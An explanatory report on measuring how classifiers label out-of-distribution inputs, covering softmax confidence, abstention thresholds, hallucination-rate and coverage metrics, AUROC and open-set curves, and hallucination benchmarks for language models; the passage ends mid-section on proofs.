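# Hallucination in classifiers: measuring the answers they give to out-of-distribution inputs

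## What a classifier does with inputs unlike its training data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. An old example is a bank's cheque reader, which maps each printed mark to a digit. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets from examples. The designers choose the categories before training, and the trained network can only return one of them. A network with the categories "cat" and "dog" will return one of the two even for a photograph of an airplane.

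Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to argue that nobody should expect a network trained only on cats and dogs to recognise the airplane as foreign. The wrong label it gives can be called a "hallucination", although researchers mostly study the problem as "out-of-distribution detection" and "open-set recognition".

### How the network arrives at a label

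Supervised training starts from pairs: a photograph, and the label that a person attached to it. From the pixels the network computes one number per label, called a logit, and a higher "dog" logit counts in favour of "dog". Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) therefore turns them into probabilities in two steps. Exponentiating each logit makes it positive and keeps the order, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. The combined operation is the softmax function,

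$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$ and $K$ is the number of labels.

For a photograph of a dog, the network might compute a logit of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, which sum to 57.3, so the probabilities are 0.953 and 0.047. The program outputs the label with the larger probability, "dog", and that probability, 0.953, is the network's confidence.

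During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the human label. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave that label. For this photograph, the penalty is about 0.05 if the human label is "dog" and about 3.05 if it is "cat". The algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty, usually going through the training set many times.

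A classifier picks the label with the highest probability, however small the lead. If two labels get 0.51 and 0.49, the program prints only the first, though *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that anyone who checks the probabilities can still see the near-tie.

### Why "none of these" gets no probability

Now the airplane. Suppose the network computes logits of −6 for "dog" and −9 for "cat", so that neither animal has much support. Softmax turns these into 0.953 and 0.047, exactly the values for the dog photograph, because the formula depends only on the difference between the logits, and the difference is three in both cases. Whatever the low values might have indicated about the picture disappears in the division. (Nothing guarantees that an airplane gets low logits in the first place.)

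Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, connects the outputs of a classifier to Bayes' theorem, and there it is easier to see what has gone missing. The probability of class $C_k$ given an input $x$ is

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid C_k)\,P(C_k)}{\sum_{j} p(x \mid C_j)\,P(C_j)}$$

where $P(C_k)$ is how common the class is and $p(x \mid C_k)$ is the density of inputs like $x$ within it. The denominator adds up the ways in which the listed classes could have produced the input, and only those. Let cats and dogs be equally common, and let the airplane picture have a density of $10^{-12}$ among dogs and $10^{-14}$ among cats. Both numbers are absurdly small, yet the probability of "dog" is 0.99. What the 0.99 measures is the chance of "dog" given that the picture shows a cat or a dog, and for an airplane that condition is false.

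This is usually called the closed-world assumption. The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes the softmax layer as dividing the whole space of possible inputs among a fixed number of classes, which it calls "unwise and improper" given how little of that space any training set covers. The training objective adds to the problem because, as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) explains, cross-entropy pushes the correct class towards a probability of 1 whether the example is close to the typical members of its class or far from those of every class.

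Applying softmax and picking the largest value forces a classifier to give an answer for any input, but does not force that answer to have high confidence. Because the probabilities sum to one, the largest of $K$ must be at least $1/K$, which is 0.5 for cats and dogs and 0.001 for a thousand labels. A network that returned 0.5 and 0.5 for every airplane would satisfy this constraint. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) states that the forced sum of one gives an outlier some known class with high probability, but the sum alone does not imply this. Confidence also depends on the parameters and the input, although for one common family of networks there is a proof that it grows far from the data.

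Confident errors are unsurprising because, as Li and colleagues point out, training rewards only features that separate the listed classes from each other. For example, a network might tell dogs from cats partly by the length of the snout. The nose of an airplane could then raise the network's "dog" logit a good deal, and nothing in training would have led the network to develop a feature for wings.

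The obvious fix is to add a third label, "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. They trained it on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra label, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for classes such as hamsters and mice, which are closer to the keyboards and porcupines. An "anything else" label covers roughly what its training examples cover, and someone has to choose those examples before knowing what inputs the classifier will receive. *Unified Classification and Rejection* instead trains a separate one-versus-all output for each label, so that every known class can score low at once.

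### Four kinds of test input

"Never seen in training" is too coarse a description for measuring what a classifier does with unfamiliar inputs. If the training set is a random sample of the cat and dog snapshots that pet owners uploaded to one website, the network could then receive four kinds of picture.

| Kind of input | Example | In the training set? | Same source as the training data? | Right label on the list? |
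|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | A dog snapshot from the sample | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New in-distribution input | Another dog snapshot from the same website | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shifted input | A cartoon of a dog | No | No | Yes |
| New-class input | An airplane | No | No | No |

The fresh snapshot, the cartoon and the airplane are all new to the network, but only the cartoon and the airplane are out of distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different source than the training data. The snapshot is in-distribution even if it looks odd. For example, a photo of a hairless cat from the same website is rare but comes from the same source, so Li and colleagues distinguish such outliers from OOD inputs.

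Most papers call the cartoon a case of covariate shift and the airplane a case of semantic shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses $P(X)$ for the distribution of inputs and $P(Y \mid X)$ for the distribution of labels given an input. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. The drawing looks nothing like a snapshot, but "dog" is still the correct label. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes that were absent from training. A better network will label cartoon dogs correctly more often, but no improvement in telling cats from dogs helps with an airplane, because both available labels are wrong.

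Definitions of OOD vary, and the choice of definition can change a result. The survey counts test data as OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that in training, which includes the cartoon. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on a detection method, uses a narrower definition that counts shifted inputs as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier ought to handle them. A network that accepts a cartoon dog and labels it "dog" has made a detection error under the survey's definition but is correct under the narrower one. Papers also distinguish "near" from "far" OOD inputs. A fox photographed on a lawn would be near, because only the class is new. *COOkeD* uses "far" for inputs that also differ markedly in appearance.

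### Training accuracy and held-out accuracy

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the classifier labels correctly. Engineers use it to check whether training fit the data. Held-out accuracy is the share of new in-distribution inputs that the classifier labels correctly, usually measured on snapshots that the engineers set aside before training. They use it to estimate how well the classifier will do on other in-distribution inputs.

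People worried about the gap between a classifier's accuracy on its training samples and its accuracy on new ones long before modern networks. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, collected several of the early papers, including one by D. H. Foley from 1972. Foley drew two sets of random samples from the same distribution, labeled them class 1 and class 2, and fitted a linear classifier to separate them. Because the classes had the same distribution, accuracy on new samples had to be 50%. Accuracy on the training samples averaged about 65% with three samples per class for every feature, and was still about 58% with ten. Foley also showed that, for normally distributed data, adding useless features without limit drives the expected error on the training samples to zero. Foley used the term "statistical trap" for the fact that a classifier can score perfectly on its training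 samples even when their labels are meaningless.

In a 1971 paper from the same collection, K. Fukunaga and D. L. Kessell tested a case where the classes do differ. They simulated measurements of the printed letters A and B and built a classifier that estimates the density of each class directly from the stored examples. With 100 examples per letter, it misclassified 0.1% of the examples it was built from. When they classified each example using only the others, a form of held-out testing, the error rate was 2.9%. The best possible classifier for these distributions has an error rate of 1.9%, so the 0.1% rate was lower than any classifier could achieve on new letters. With 400 examples per letter, the two rates were closer, at 0.65% and 2.2%.

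Bishop warns against trying to reach 100% accuracy on the training set by training a network more on the examples it gets wrong, because this changes the effective distribution of the data and makes the output probabilities less likely to be correct.

Held-out accuracy fixes the problem that Foley described, but it doesn't measure how the network responds to the airplane, because training and held-out accuracy both use only the network's outputs on pictures of cats and dogs. Two networks could give the same outputs on every such picture, and so have identical training and held-out accuracies, while one returned "dog" at 0.99 for airplanes and the other returned 0.5 for each label. Only experiments can show whether accurate networks tend to behave better on inputs unlike their training data.

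### Withholding an answer

The engineers who built the first character readers did not want them to answer every time. C. K. Chow's 1957 paper, also in Agrawala's collection, treats a machine that reads magnetic-ink characters on cheques. For $c$ possible characters Chow allows $c+1$ decisions, the extra one being to reject the mark. Each outcome has a cost, with a misreading costing more than a rejection and a rejection more than a correct reading. If the costs are the same for every character, the rule with the lowest expected cost is to answer only when the probability of the most likely character reaches the threshold

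$$\beta = \frac{w_m - w_r}{w_m - w_c}$$

where $w_m$, $w_r$ and $w_c$ are the costs of a misreading, a rejection and a correct reading. If a correct reading costs 0, a rejection 1 and a misreading 10, the threshold is 0.9. At a probability of exactly 0.9, answering carries an expected cost of 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as rejecting. Withholding an answer in this way is abstention.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that, for the optimum system, the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. An engineer can therefore estimate errors by counting rejections, without a person checking every character. This relies on the probabilities being right, and Chow assumes that the prior probabilities of the listed characters sum to one, so the calculation excludes inputs that are not characters, such as ink blots. Chow's reject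 option is for marks that could be either of two characters. Bishop also motivates the rule by expecting most errors where the classes overlap and the largest probability is low.

An image of an airplane need not fall in the region where a classifier's cat and dog classes overlap. Bishop addressed such inputs in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). He identified novel data, meaning inputs that differ significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of error once a network is in routine use. He a gave a quantitative procedure for assessing how novel an input is, related novelty to the reliability of the network's output, and tested the procedure on a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines. At about the same time, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, Smyth encountered the same problem in fault monitoring at the Jet Propulsion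 Laboratory, where prior knowledge and training data may support only an incomplete model of the possible classes.

Although earlier work separated ambiguity from novelty, one of the most common ways to screen for OOD inputs today is to apply Chow's comparison to softmax, accepting the input if the largest probability reaches a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Li and colleagues report that this simple method remains competitive with later ones. In the two-label network, the larger probability is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 or lower accepts every input. At a threshold of 0.9, the network abstains on an airplane that scores 0.6 but still labels the one that scored 0.953 a dog. The share of airplanes it labels therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the network.

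## What counts as a hallucinated answer, and how to compute the rate

In language models, the programs behind chatbots, a "hallucination" is a false answer presented as true. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, also use the word for the label that a classifier gives to an input from an unseen class. They make the comparison because, if the two failures are alike, methods built to detect unfamiliar images might also detect a chatbot's false answers.

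### Testing the analogy on a language model

A language model is technically a classifier too. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before each token, its last layer computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, just as an image network computes one for every label. The vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of entries, many more than a list of labels.

Liu and colleagues adapted two scores from OOD detection. Both use the feature vector $z$, which is the list of numbers that enters the last layer, and the weight vector $w_v$ that the last layer holds for each token $v$. The logit for $v$ is $w_v^\top z + b_v$, where $b_v$ is a constant. The score called NCI measures how closely $z$ points in the direction of the winning token's weight vector, after subtracting the average feature vector of the training data. The score called fDBD measures how far $z$ would have to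 move before another token won. For a winning token $\hat{c}$ and a rival $c$, that distance is at least

$$\frac{\left|(w_{\hat{c}} - w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat{c}} - b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$$

which is the gap between the two logits divided by the distance between the two weight vectors. Liu and colleagues average each score over the tokens of an answer and flag the answer as a hallucination if the average is low.

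Both scores had to be adapted for language models. Computing the average feature vector over a language model's whole training set is impractical, so they replaced it with the point where all tokens' logits are as equal as possible. For fDBD, they also tried using only the strongest competing tokens at each step, because the distance to an irrelevant token is always large and mostly adds noise.

The case study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and multiple-choice questions from CSQA, a commonsense test. One question is where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the correct choice is a bank. The baseline score was perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. Scores were compared by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random correct answer gets a better score than a random wrong one, so 50% is chance.

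| Score | AUROC on CSQA |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2% |
| NCI, with the average estimated from CSQA training questions | 62.8% |
| NCI, with the equal-logit point | 66.1% |
| fDBD, all rival tokens | 68.2% |
| fDBD, the 1,000 strongest rivals | 69.2% |

These numbers are modest. At 69.2%, the wrong answer outranks the correct one in about three pairs out of ten. Another simple baseline, based on the largest softmax probability, reached 66.0%, level with NCI. The lead over perplexity was wider in some tests. For example, on a set of multiple-choice maths problems with Qwen-2.5-7B, perplexity reached 71.7% and both new scores reached about 78.2%. Liu and colleagues also say the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, a quiz dataset where answers are often only a few tokens long.

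The bigger limitation is that the experiment had no inputs known to be OOD. For language models, Liu and colleagues count any incorrect response as a hallucination, and nobody established which of the questions, if any, were unlike the model's training data. The results show that scores built for OOD detection carry some information about when a language model is wrong, but not that it was wrong because the question was unfamiliar. For classifiers, the paper supplies a name and a plausible analogy, but any claim about how often classifiers hallucinate needs other evidence.

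### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers are different things

Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology*, argue against treating hallucination detection as OOD detection. Pathologists dye a slice of tissue before examining it under a microscope. In virtual staining, a network takes an image of the undyed tissue and generates the picture that the dye would have produced, though some networks instead convert one dye into another. Oh and colleagues say that the network hallucinates when the generated picture differs from the real stained slice, for example when cell nuclei are missing from it.

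They conclude that being OOD is "neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination". It is not sufficient because a network can still produce good output on an unfamiliar slide. When they shifted the test images away from the training data, output quality fell only slightly, so flagging every unfamiliar slide would mostly produce false alarms. A network can also go wrong on a familiar slide, so being OOD is not necessary either. The undyed image may not contain enough information to determine the stain, and many different networks may fit the training data equally well, even though most of them are wrong somewhere.

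Oh and colleagues also tested detectors by discarding the images that each one rated least reliable and checking whether the remaining images were more accurate. They scored the detectors on a scale where 0 is as good as discarding images in a random order and 100 is a perfect order. ALOCC, an anomaly detection method, averaged −0.7 over 14 combinations of staining task and network. Their own method, which they tuned to predict inaccurate output, averaged 52.4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ALOCC because they ran it with default settings and suggest that it may need careful tuning for each task.

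The objection holds for virtual staining, and it would rule out any definition that equated "OOD" with "hallucinated". Here, an answer counts as hallucinated if the input is OOD and the answer is wrong, or could not have been right because no label fits. A network that labels a cartoon dog "dog" has not hallucinated, although the cartoon is OOD. A network that withholds its answer on an airplane has not hallucinated either, because it gave no answer.

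For new-class inputs the two conditions reduce to one, because every label the classifier can give is wrong, so every answer is a hallucination. Oh and colleagues make this exception, writing that closed-set classification "must reject novel labels by design", whereas a staining network may correctly draw a tissue type absent from its training data.

If the network labels an ordinary photo of a cat "dog", Liu and Oh would both call this a hallucination, but this report calls it an ordinary error. Either term is reasonable. We keep the two kinds of error separate because held-out accuracy already counts errors on in-distribution inputs, and a single figure for both could hide worse results on airplanes behind better results on cats and dogs.

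### The rate, the threshold and the coverage

Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's confidence on an input $x$, let $\tau$ be the threshold, and let $Q$ be the source of the new-class inputs, for instance a collection of airplane photographs. The hallucination rate is the probability that the classifier answers:

$$H(\tau) = P_{x \sim Q}\big(s(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

We estimate the rate by running the classifier on a sample from $Q$ and dividing the number of answers by the number of inputs. We don't have to check the answers, because none of them can be right.

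Shifted inputs do have a right label, so there the answer must also be wrong. If $S$ is the source of the shifted inputs, $y$ the right label and $\hat{y}(x)$ the label that the classifier names, the rate is

$$H_S(\tau) = P_{(x,y) \sim S}\big(s(x) \ge \tau \ \text{ and } \ \hat{y}(x) \ne y\big)$$

Suppose a network trained to classify cats and dogs answers 80 of 100 cartoons of them, 60 correctly, and also answers 80 of 100 airplanes. Its hallucination rate is 20% on the cartoons and 80% on the airplanes. Pooling the two sets gives 50%, but that figure depends on how many of each the tester collected, so the two rates should stay separate. The denominator of each rate is the number of OOD inputs in that set, including those on which the network abstained. Dividing by the number of answers instead would give 100% on new-class inputs, such as the airplanes, for any classifier that answered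 even once.

Papers on OOD detection usually call $H(\tau)$ the false positive rate, because they treat "this input is in-distribution" as the positive prediction. "Hallucination rate" is a plainer name for the same number, but it isn't a standard name for any classifier metric.

A classifier that never abstains has a hallucination rate of 100% on new-class inputs by construction. That holds for the best image network in the world and for one with random parameters. At the other extreme, a classifier that never answers has a rate of 0%. Both figures are true and neither is informative, so a rate needs a second number next to it, the coverage:

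$$C(\tau) = P_{x \sim P}\big(s(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

where $P$ is the source of the training data. Coverage is the share of in-distribution inputs that the classifier answers at the same threshold. Raising the threshold lowers $H$ and $C$ together (or leaves them where they are), and a useful classifier is one for which $H$ falls much faster.

Stating the threshold alone is not enough, because a confidence of 0.9 does not mean the same thing in two networks. Take the dog photograph with logits of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", which gave a confidence of 0.953. Halving every logit changes none of the network's labels but lowers its confidence on this photograph to 0.818. With a threshold of 0.9, the original network answers and the one with halved logits abstains. The two networks would have different hallucination rates at that threshold, even though they rank the two labels identically on every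 input.

### Two classifiers with perfect training accuracy

Suppose an engineer tests classifiers A and B, each at its own threshold, on 1,000 new in-distribution inputs and 1,000 new-class inputs. Both classifiers label all their training examples correctly.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Answers to 1,000 in-distribution inputs | 900 | 880 |
| Answers to 1,000 new-class inputs | 400 | 50 |
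| Coverage | 90% | 88% |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 5% |

A hallucinates eight times as often as B, and nothing about the training accuracy gives this away. But a person who uses the classifier sees a stream of answers and would probably rather know what share of those answers are hallucinated. That depends on how many of the inputs belong to new classes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, describe the inputs to a deployed classifier as a mixture in which a share $\pi$ is OOD and the rest is in-distribution, and they treat $\pi$ as unknown. If all the OOD inputs belong to new classes, the hallucinated answers make up a share $\pi H$ of the stream and the answers to in-distribution inputs a share $(1-\pi)C$. The share of all answers that are hallucinated is therefore

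$$F = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)\,C}$$

In a stream of 1,000 inputs of which 100 belong to new classes, A gives 40 hallucinated answers (40% of 100) and 810 other answers (90% of 900), so the hallucinated share of its answers is 40/850, or 4.7%. B gives 5 hallucinated answers and 792 others, so its share is 5/797, or 0.6%. If half of the stream belongs to new classes, A gives 200 hallucinated answers and 450 others, B gives 25 and 440, and the shares rise to 30.8% and 5.4%.

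| Share of new-class inputs in the stream | Hallucinated share of A's answers | Hallucinated share of B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 30.8% | 5.4% |

Classifier A, at the same threshold, could therefore look fairly reliable on one stream and alarming on another. $H$ and $C$ do not change with the mixture, as long as the inputs come from the same two sources, so they are better to measure in a laboratory than $F$. Anyone with an estimate of $\pi$ can then use them to calculate $F$ for their own stream.

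A is the better choice when new-class inputs are rare enough, because B withholds 20 more answers per 1,000 in-distribution inputs. The cheque-reader example set the costs at 10 for a wrong answer, 1 for a withheld one and 0 for a right one. With those costs, and if all the in-distribution answers are right, A costs an average of 0.10 per in-distribution input and 4.6 per new-class input, while B costs 0.12 and 1.45. A therefore has the lower average cost only when fewer than about 0.6% of inputs, or roughly one in 160, belong to new classes.

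Given these figures, A and B could even be the same network at two thresholds, if the extra 20 in-distribution inputs and the extra 350 new-class inputs all have confidences between those thresholds. To tell whether one network is better than another, the engineer has to compare them at equal coverage or across all thresholds.

### FPR95, AUROC and the open-set curve

FPR95 fixes coverage by convention. It is the share of OOD inputs that a classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. For new-class inputs, this is $H$ at 95% coverage. The engineer would lower the thresholds of A and B until each answered 950 of the 1,000 ordinary inputs, and then count the new-class inputs that each answered. On shifted inputs, FPR95 differs from the hallucination rate because it includes the cartoon dogs that the classifier labeled correctly.

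FPR95 describes the classifier only at 95% coverage. An engineer might be willing to send 20% of ordinary inputs to a person if that eliminated nearly all the hallucinations, but FPR95 doesn't show whether it would. FPR95 also doesn't depend on whether the classifier's in-distribution answers are right, so a network that confidently mislabels a third of its cats and dogs can have an excellent FPR95.

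AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses every threshold at once. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted, $C(\tau)$, against the share of OOD inputs accepted, $H(\tau)$, as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, popularised the measure for detecting OOD inputs, with the largest softmax probability as the score. They note that AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input has a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD input.

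AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving the logits of the cat-and-dog network would not change it. It therefore does not measure how confident the classifier is. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on handwritten digits and gave it pictures of letters in various typefaces. The AUROC was 85%, but the network's average confidence on the letters was 92%. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have let many letters through as digits.

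Two classifiers with the same AUROC can also behave very differently at the threshold that matters. Consider two invented ones:

- With classifier X, 10% of the new-class inputs score higher than every in-distribution input, and the other 90% score lower than every in-distribution input.
- With classifier Y, 10% of the in-distribution inputs score lower than every new-class input, and the other 90% score higher than every new-class input.

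X and Y both have an AUROC of 0.9. At 95% coverage, X hallucinates on 10% of new-class inputs and Y on all of them, because Y's threshold has to be below the score of every new-class input to accept enough of the low-scoring ordinary inputs. At 90% coverage, X still hallucinates on 10%, but Y hallucinates on none. An engineer who can accept 90% coverage should choose Y, although its FPR95 is the worst possible.

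AUROC also depends on the classifier's accuracy on in-distribution inputs. Networks often have lower confidence on inputs that they mislabel, which makes these inputs hard to tell apart from OOD inputs. Krumpl and colleagues therefore report two AUROCs, one for correctly labeled in-distribution inputs against OOD inputs and one for mislabeled in-distribution inputs against OOD inputs. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by held-out accuracy. For example, if the AUROC is 0.95 for the correctly labeled inputs and 0.60 for the mislabeled ones, the overall AUROC is 0.866 at a held-out accuracy of 76% and 0.915 at 90%. This increase comes entirely from labeling more in-distribution inputs correctly, and the scores of the OOD inputs need not have changed.

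Finally, AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is "not ideal" when one group is much larger than the other, and they also report the area under the precision-recall curve. With in-distribution inputs as the positive group, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution, or $1 - F$. Precision therefore depends on how common OOD inputs are in the test set. In the test with 1,000 inputs of each kind, A's precision is 900/1,300, or 69.2%, which is correct for a stream in which half the inputs are new-class but far too low for one in which 10% are.

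Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, criticise that area for another reason. They show precision-recall curves from an advertising competition in which the algorithm with the largest area was the best one at almost no individual level of recall. They propose a curve that keeps the operating points visible and also takes account of whether the answers are right. For each threshold $\theta$ they compute two shares:

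$$\mathrm{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known-class inputs that the classifier answers correctly with confidence above } \theta}{\text{all known-class inputs}}$$

$$\mathrm{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown-class inputs that the classifier answers with confidence of at least } \theta}{\text{all unknown-class inputs}}$$

CCR stands for correct classification rate, and the FPR here is $H(\theta)$. Plotting CCR against $H(\theta)$ gives the open-set classification rate curve, or open-set curve. At its right-hand end, the threshold is so low that the classifier answers every input, so $H$ is 100% and the CCR equals the ordinary held-out accuracy. Moving left along the curve shows how many correct answers the classifier loses as the threshold rises.

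If A and B each give 30 wrong in-distribution answers, A's point on the open-set curve is 87% correct at a hallucination rate of 40%, and B's is 85% correct at a rate of 5%. In the stream with 10% new-class inputs, these errors also raise the share of wrong answers the user gets, from 4.7% to 7.9% for A and from 0.6% to 4.0% for B. Most of A's wrong answers in that stream are still hallucinations, but most of B's are wrong answers to in-distribution inputs.

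Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network in the usual way on handwritten digits, then tested it on Devanagari characters, letters in various typefaces, and small photographs of objects and animals. Their results show how much the curve depends on the choice of unknown inputs. The table gives the share of digits the network answered correctly when the threshold held the hallucination rate at each of three levels.

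| Unknown inputs | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 1% | Rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 0% | 7.8% | 90.1% |
| Letters in various typefaces | 34.0% | 49.5% | 82.9% |
| Small photographs | 86.2% | 92.9% | 96.4% |

Every row uses the same network and digits. An engineer who tested only with photographs would conclude that the network can reach a 1% hallucination rate while losing very few correct answers, but one who tested with Devanagari would conclude that the network is useless at that rate. The curves for Devanagari characters and typeface letters also cross. At a 10% rate, the network keeps more correct answers when tested with Devanagari than with typeface letters, but at 1% it keeps far fewer.

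A hallucination rate is defined only for a particular classifier, threshold and source of test inputs. A classifier of cats and dogs has no general rate on "unfamiliar inputs", because nobody can draw a random sample from everything that is neither a cat nor a dog.

The open-set curve does not show the threshold on either axis, so a reader who wants to use a point on the curve must find its threshold elsewhere. A CCR of 85% could mean that the classifier got 15% of the ordinary inputs wrong or that it withheld those answers, and these may have very different consequences. Like AUROC, the curve does not depend on $\pi$. When algorithms face different numbers of unknowns, Dhamija and colleagues suggest plotting the raw number accepted, which is similar to counting hallucinated boxes in tests of object detectors.

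### How many test inputs it takes

These numbers are estimates from a sample. A answered 400 of 1,000 new-class inputs, a rate of 40% with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. B answered 50 of 1,000, a rate of 5% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.7% to 6.5%. The difference between A and B is too large to be chance, but 1,000 inputs are too few to distinguish B from a classifier with a rate of 6%.

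A test that finds no hallucinated answers does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $h$ and the test inputs are independent, the chance of seeing no hallucinated answer in $n$ trials is $(1-h)^n$. A classifier with a true rate of 1% would thus pass a test of 300 inputs without a single hallucination about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). After such a result, the tester can claim only that the rate is below about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general the limit is about $3/n$, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 new-class inputs with no answer to any of them.

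The smallest nonzero rate that can be measured therefore depends on the size of the test set. One of the sets that Dhamija and colleagues used has 4,500 images of unknown classes, so a single accepted image is about 0.02% of the set. Their table has no entry for this set at a rate of 0.01%.

The formula also assumes that each input is drawn independently from $Q$. Three hundred photographs of the same ten airplanes give a much less precise estimate than 300 photographs of different airplanes, because a network fooled by one photograph of an airplane will probably be fooled by another of the same airplane. Testing on more airplanes also doesn't measure how the network responds to foxes. The margin of error covers only the random variation in sampling from the source the tester chose, and the choice of source can affect the rate far more, as the digit network showed.

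### Other denominators for language models

The "hallucination rates" in language model evaluations are often not comparable with $H(\tau)$ or with one another. The closest parallel to $H(\tau)$ is in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (2024), which uses questions that have no answer in the accompanying text. Any response other than "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, just as any label does for an airplane.

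*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (2024) defines hallucination more formally. It assumes that a true mechanism produces responses to a query, and counts a response as a hallucination if it is outside the set of likely responses under that mechanism. The true hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates such a response to a given query. A classifier's answer to a given input is normally fixed, so the rate for one airplane would be 0 or 1, and $H(\tau)$ is an average over many airplanes. The generative rate also has a minimum above zero, which $H(\tau)$ does not. If the likely set covers 95% of the true responses, even a model that reproduced the mechanism perfectly would hallucinate 5% of the time.

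Most benchmarks count hallucinated responses but divide by different totals. *HalluScore* (2026) divides by all responses. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from the total for one of its two rates. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) counts refusals as incorrect responses and reports the share of incorrect responses that were not refusals.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, made a similar choice for a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The prompt tells the model that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, and a second model grades each response as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or an abstention ($a$). The hallucination rate is

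$$\frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

so the correct answers are not in the denominator at all. The idea is close to $H(\tau)$, in that both take the cases where the system did not have the right answer and ask how often it answered anyway. But new-class inputs are the same for every classifier, whereas here each model has its own set of questions in the denominator, and a model that knows more is left with fewer and perhaps harder ones.

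According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on this benchmark in April 2026, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get fully right, so about 37% of all its responses were wrong. The table converts this result and two from Jackson and colleagues in the same way. The last column leaves out abstentions and partially correct answers.

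| Model | Correct | Reported hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest reported hallucination rate of the three models. It abstained often, which Jackson and colleagues reasonably count in its favour. When it did answer, though, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5. GPT-5.5 had the highest reported rate but the lowest share of wrong answers among those it gave.

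Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a more recent model, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting, with an accuracy of 67% and an overall index of 43. The 2025 paper defines the index as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The benchmark has since moved to version 1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. If the formulas are unchanged, about 24% of all the model's responses were wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 73% by the benchmark's definition, or about 26% if only right and wrong answers are counted.

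The lowest hallucination rate on the same board is 1%, from a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer, whether it answers the others or declines most of them too, and the rate alone does not show which it did.

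## What can be proved

Some claims about hallucination rates can be proved without an experiment. For example, a perfect score on the training set puts no upper limit on the hallucination rate, and two very simple classifiers are enough to prove this.

### Perfect training accuracy allows any hallucination rate

The lookup table is a classifier that stores every training picture with its label. Given a new picture, it returns the stored label if it has an exact copy and abstains otherwise. The nearest-neighbour rule stores the same pictures but always answers. It returns the label of the stored picture closest to the new one, measured, for instance, by the sum of squared differences between their pixels.

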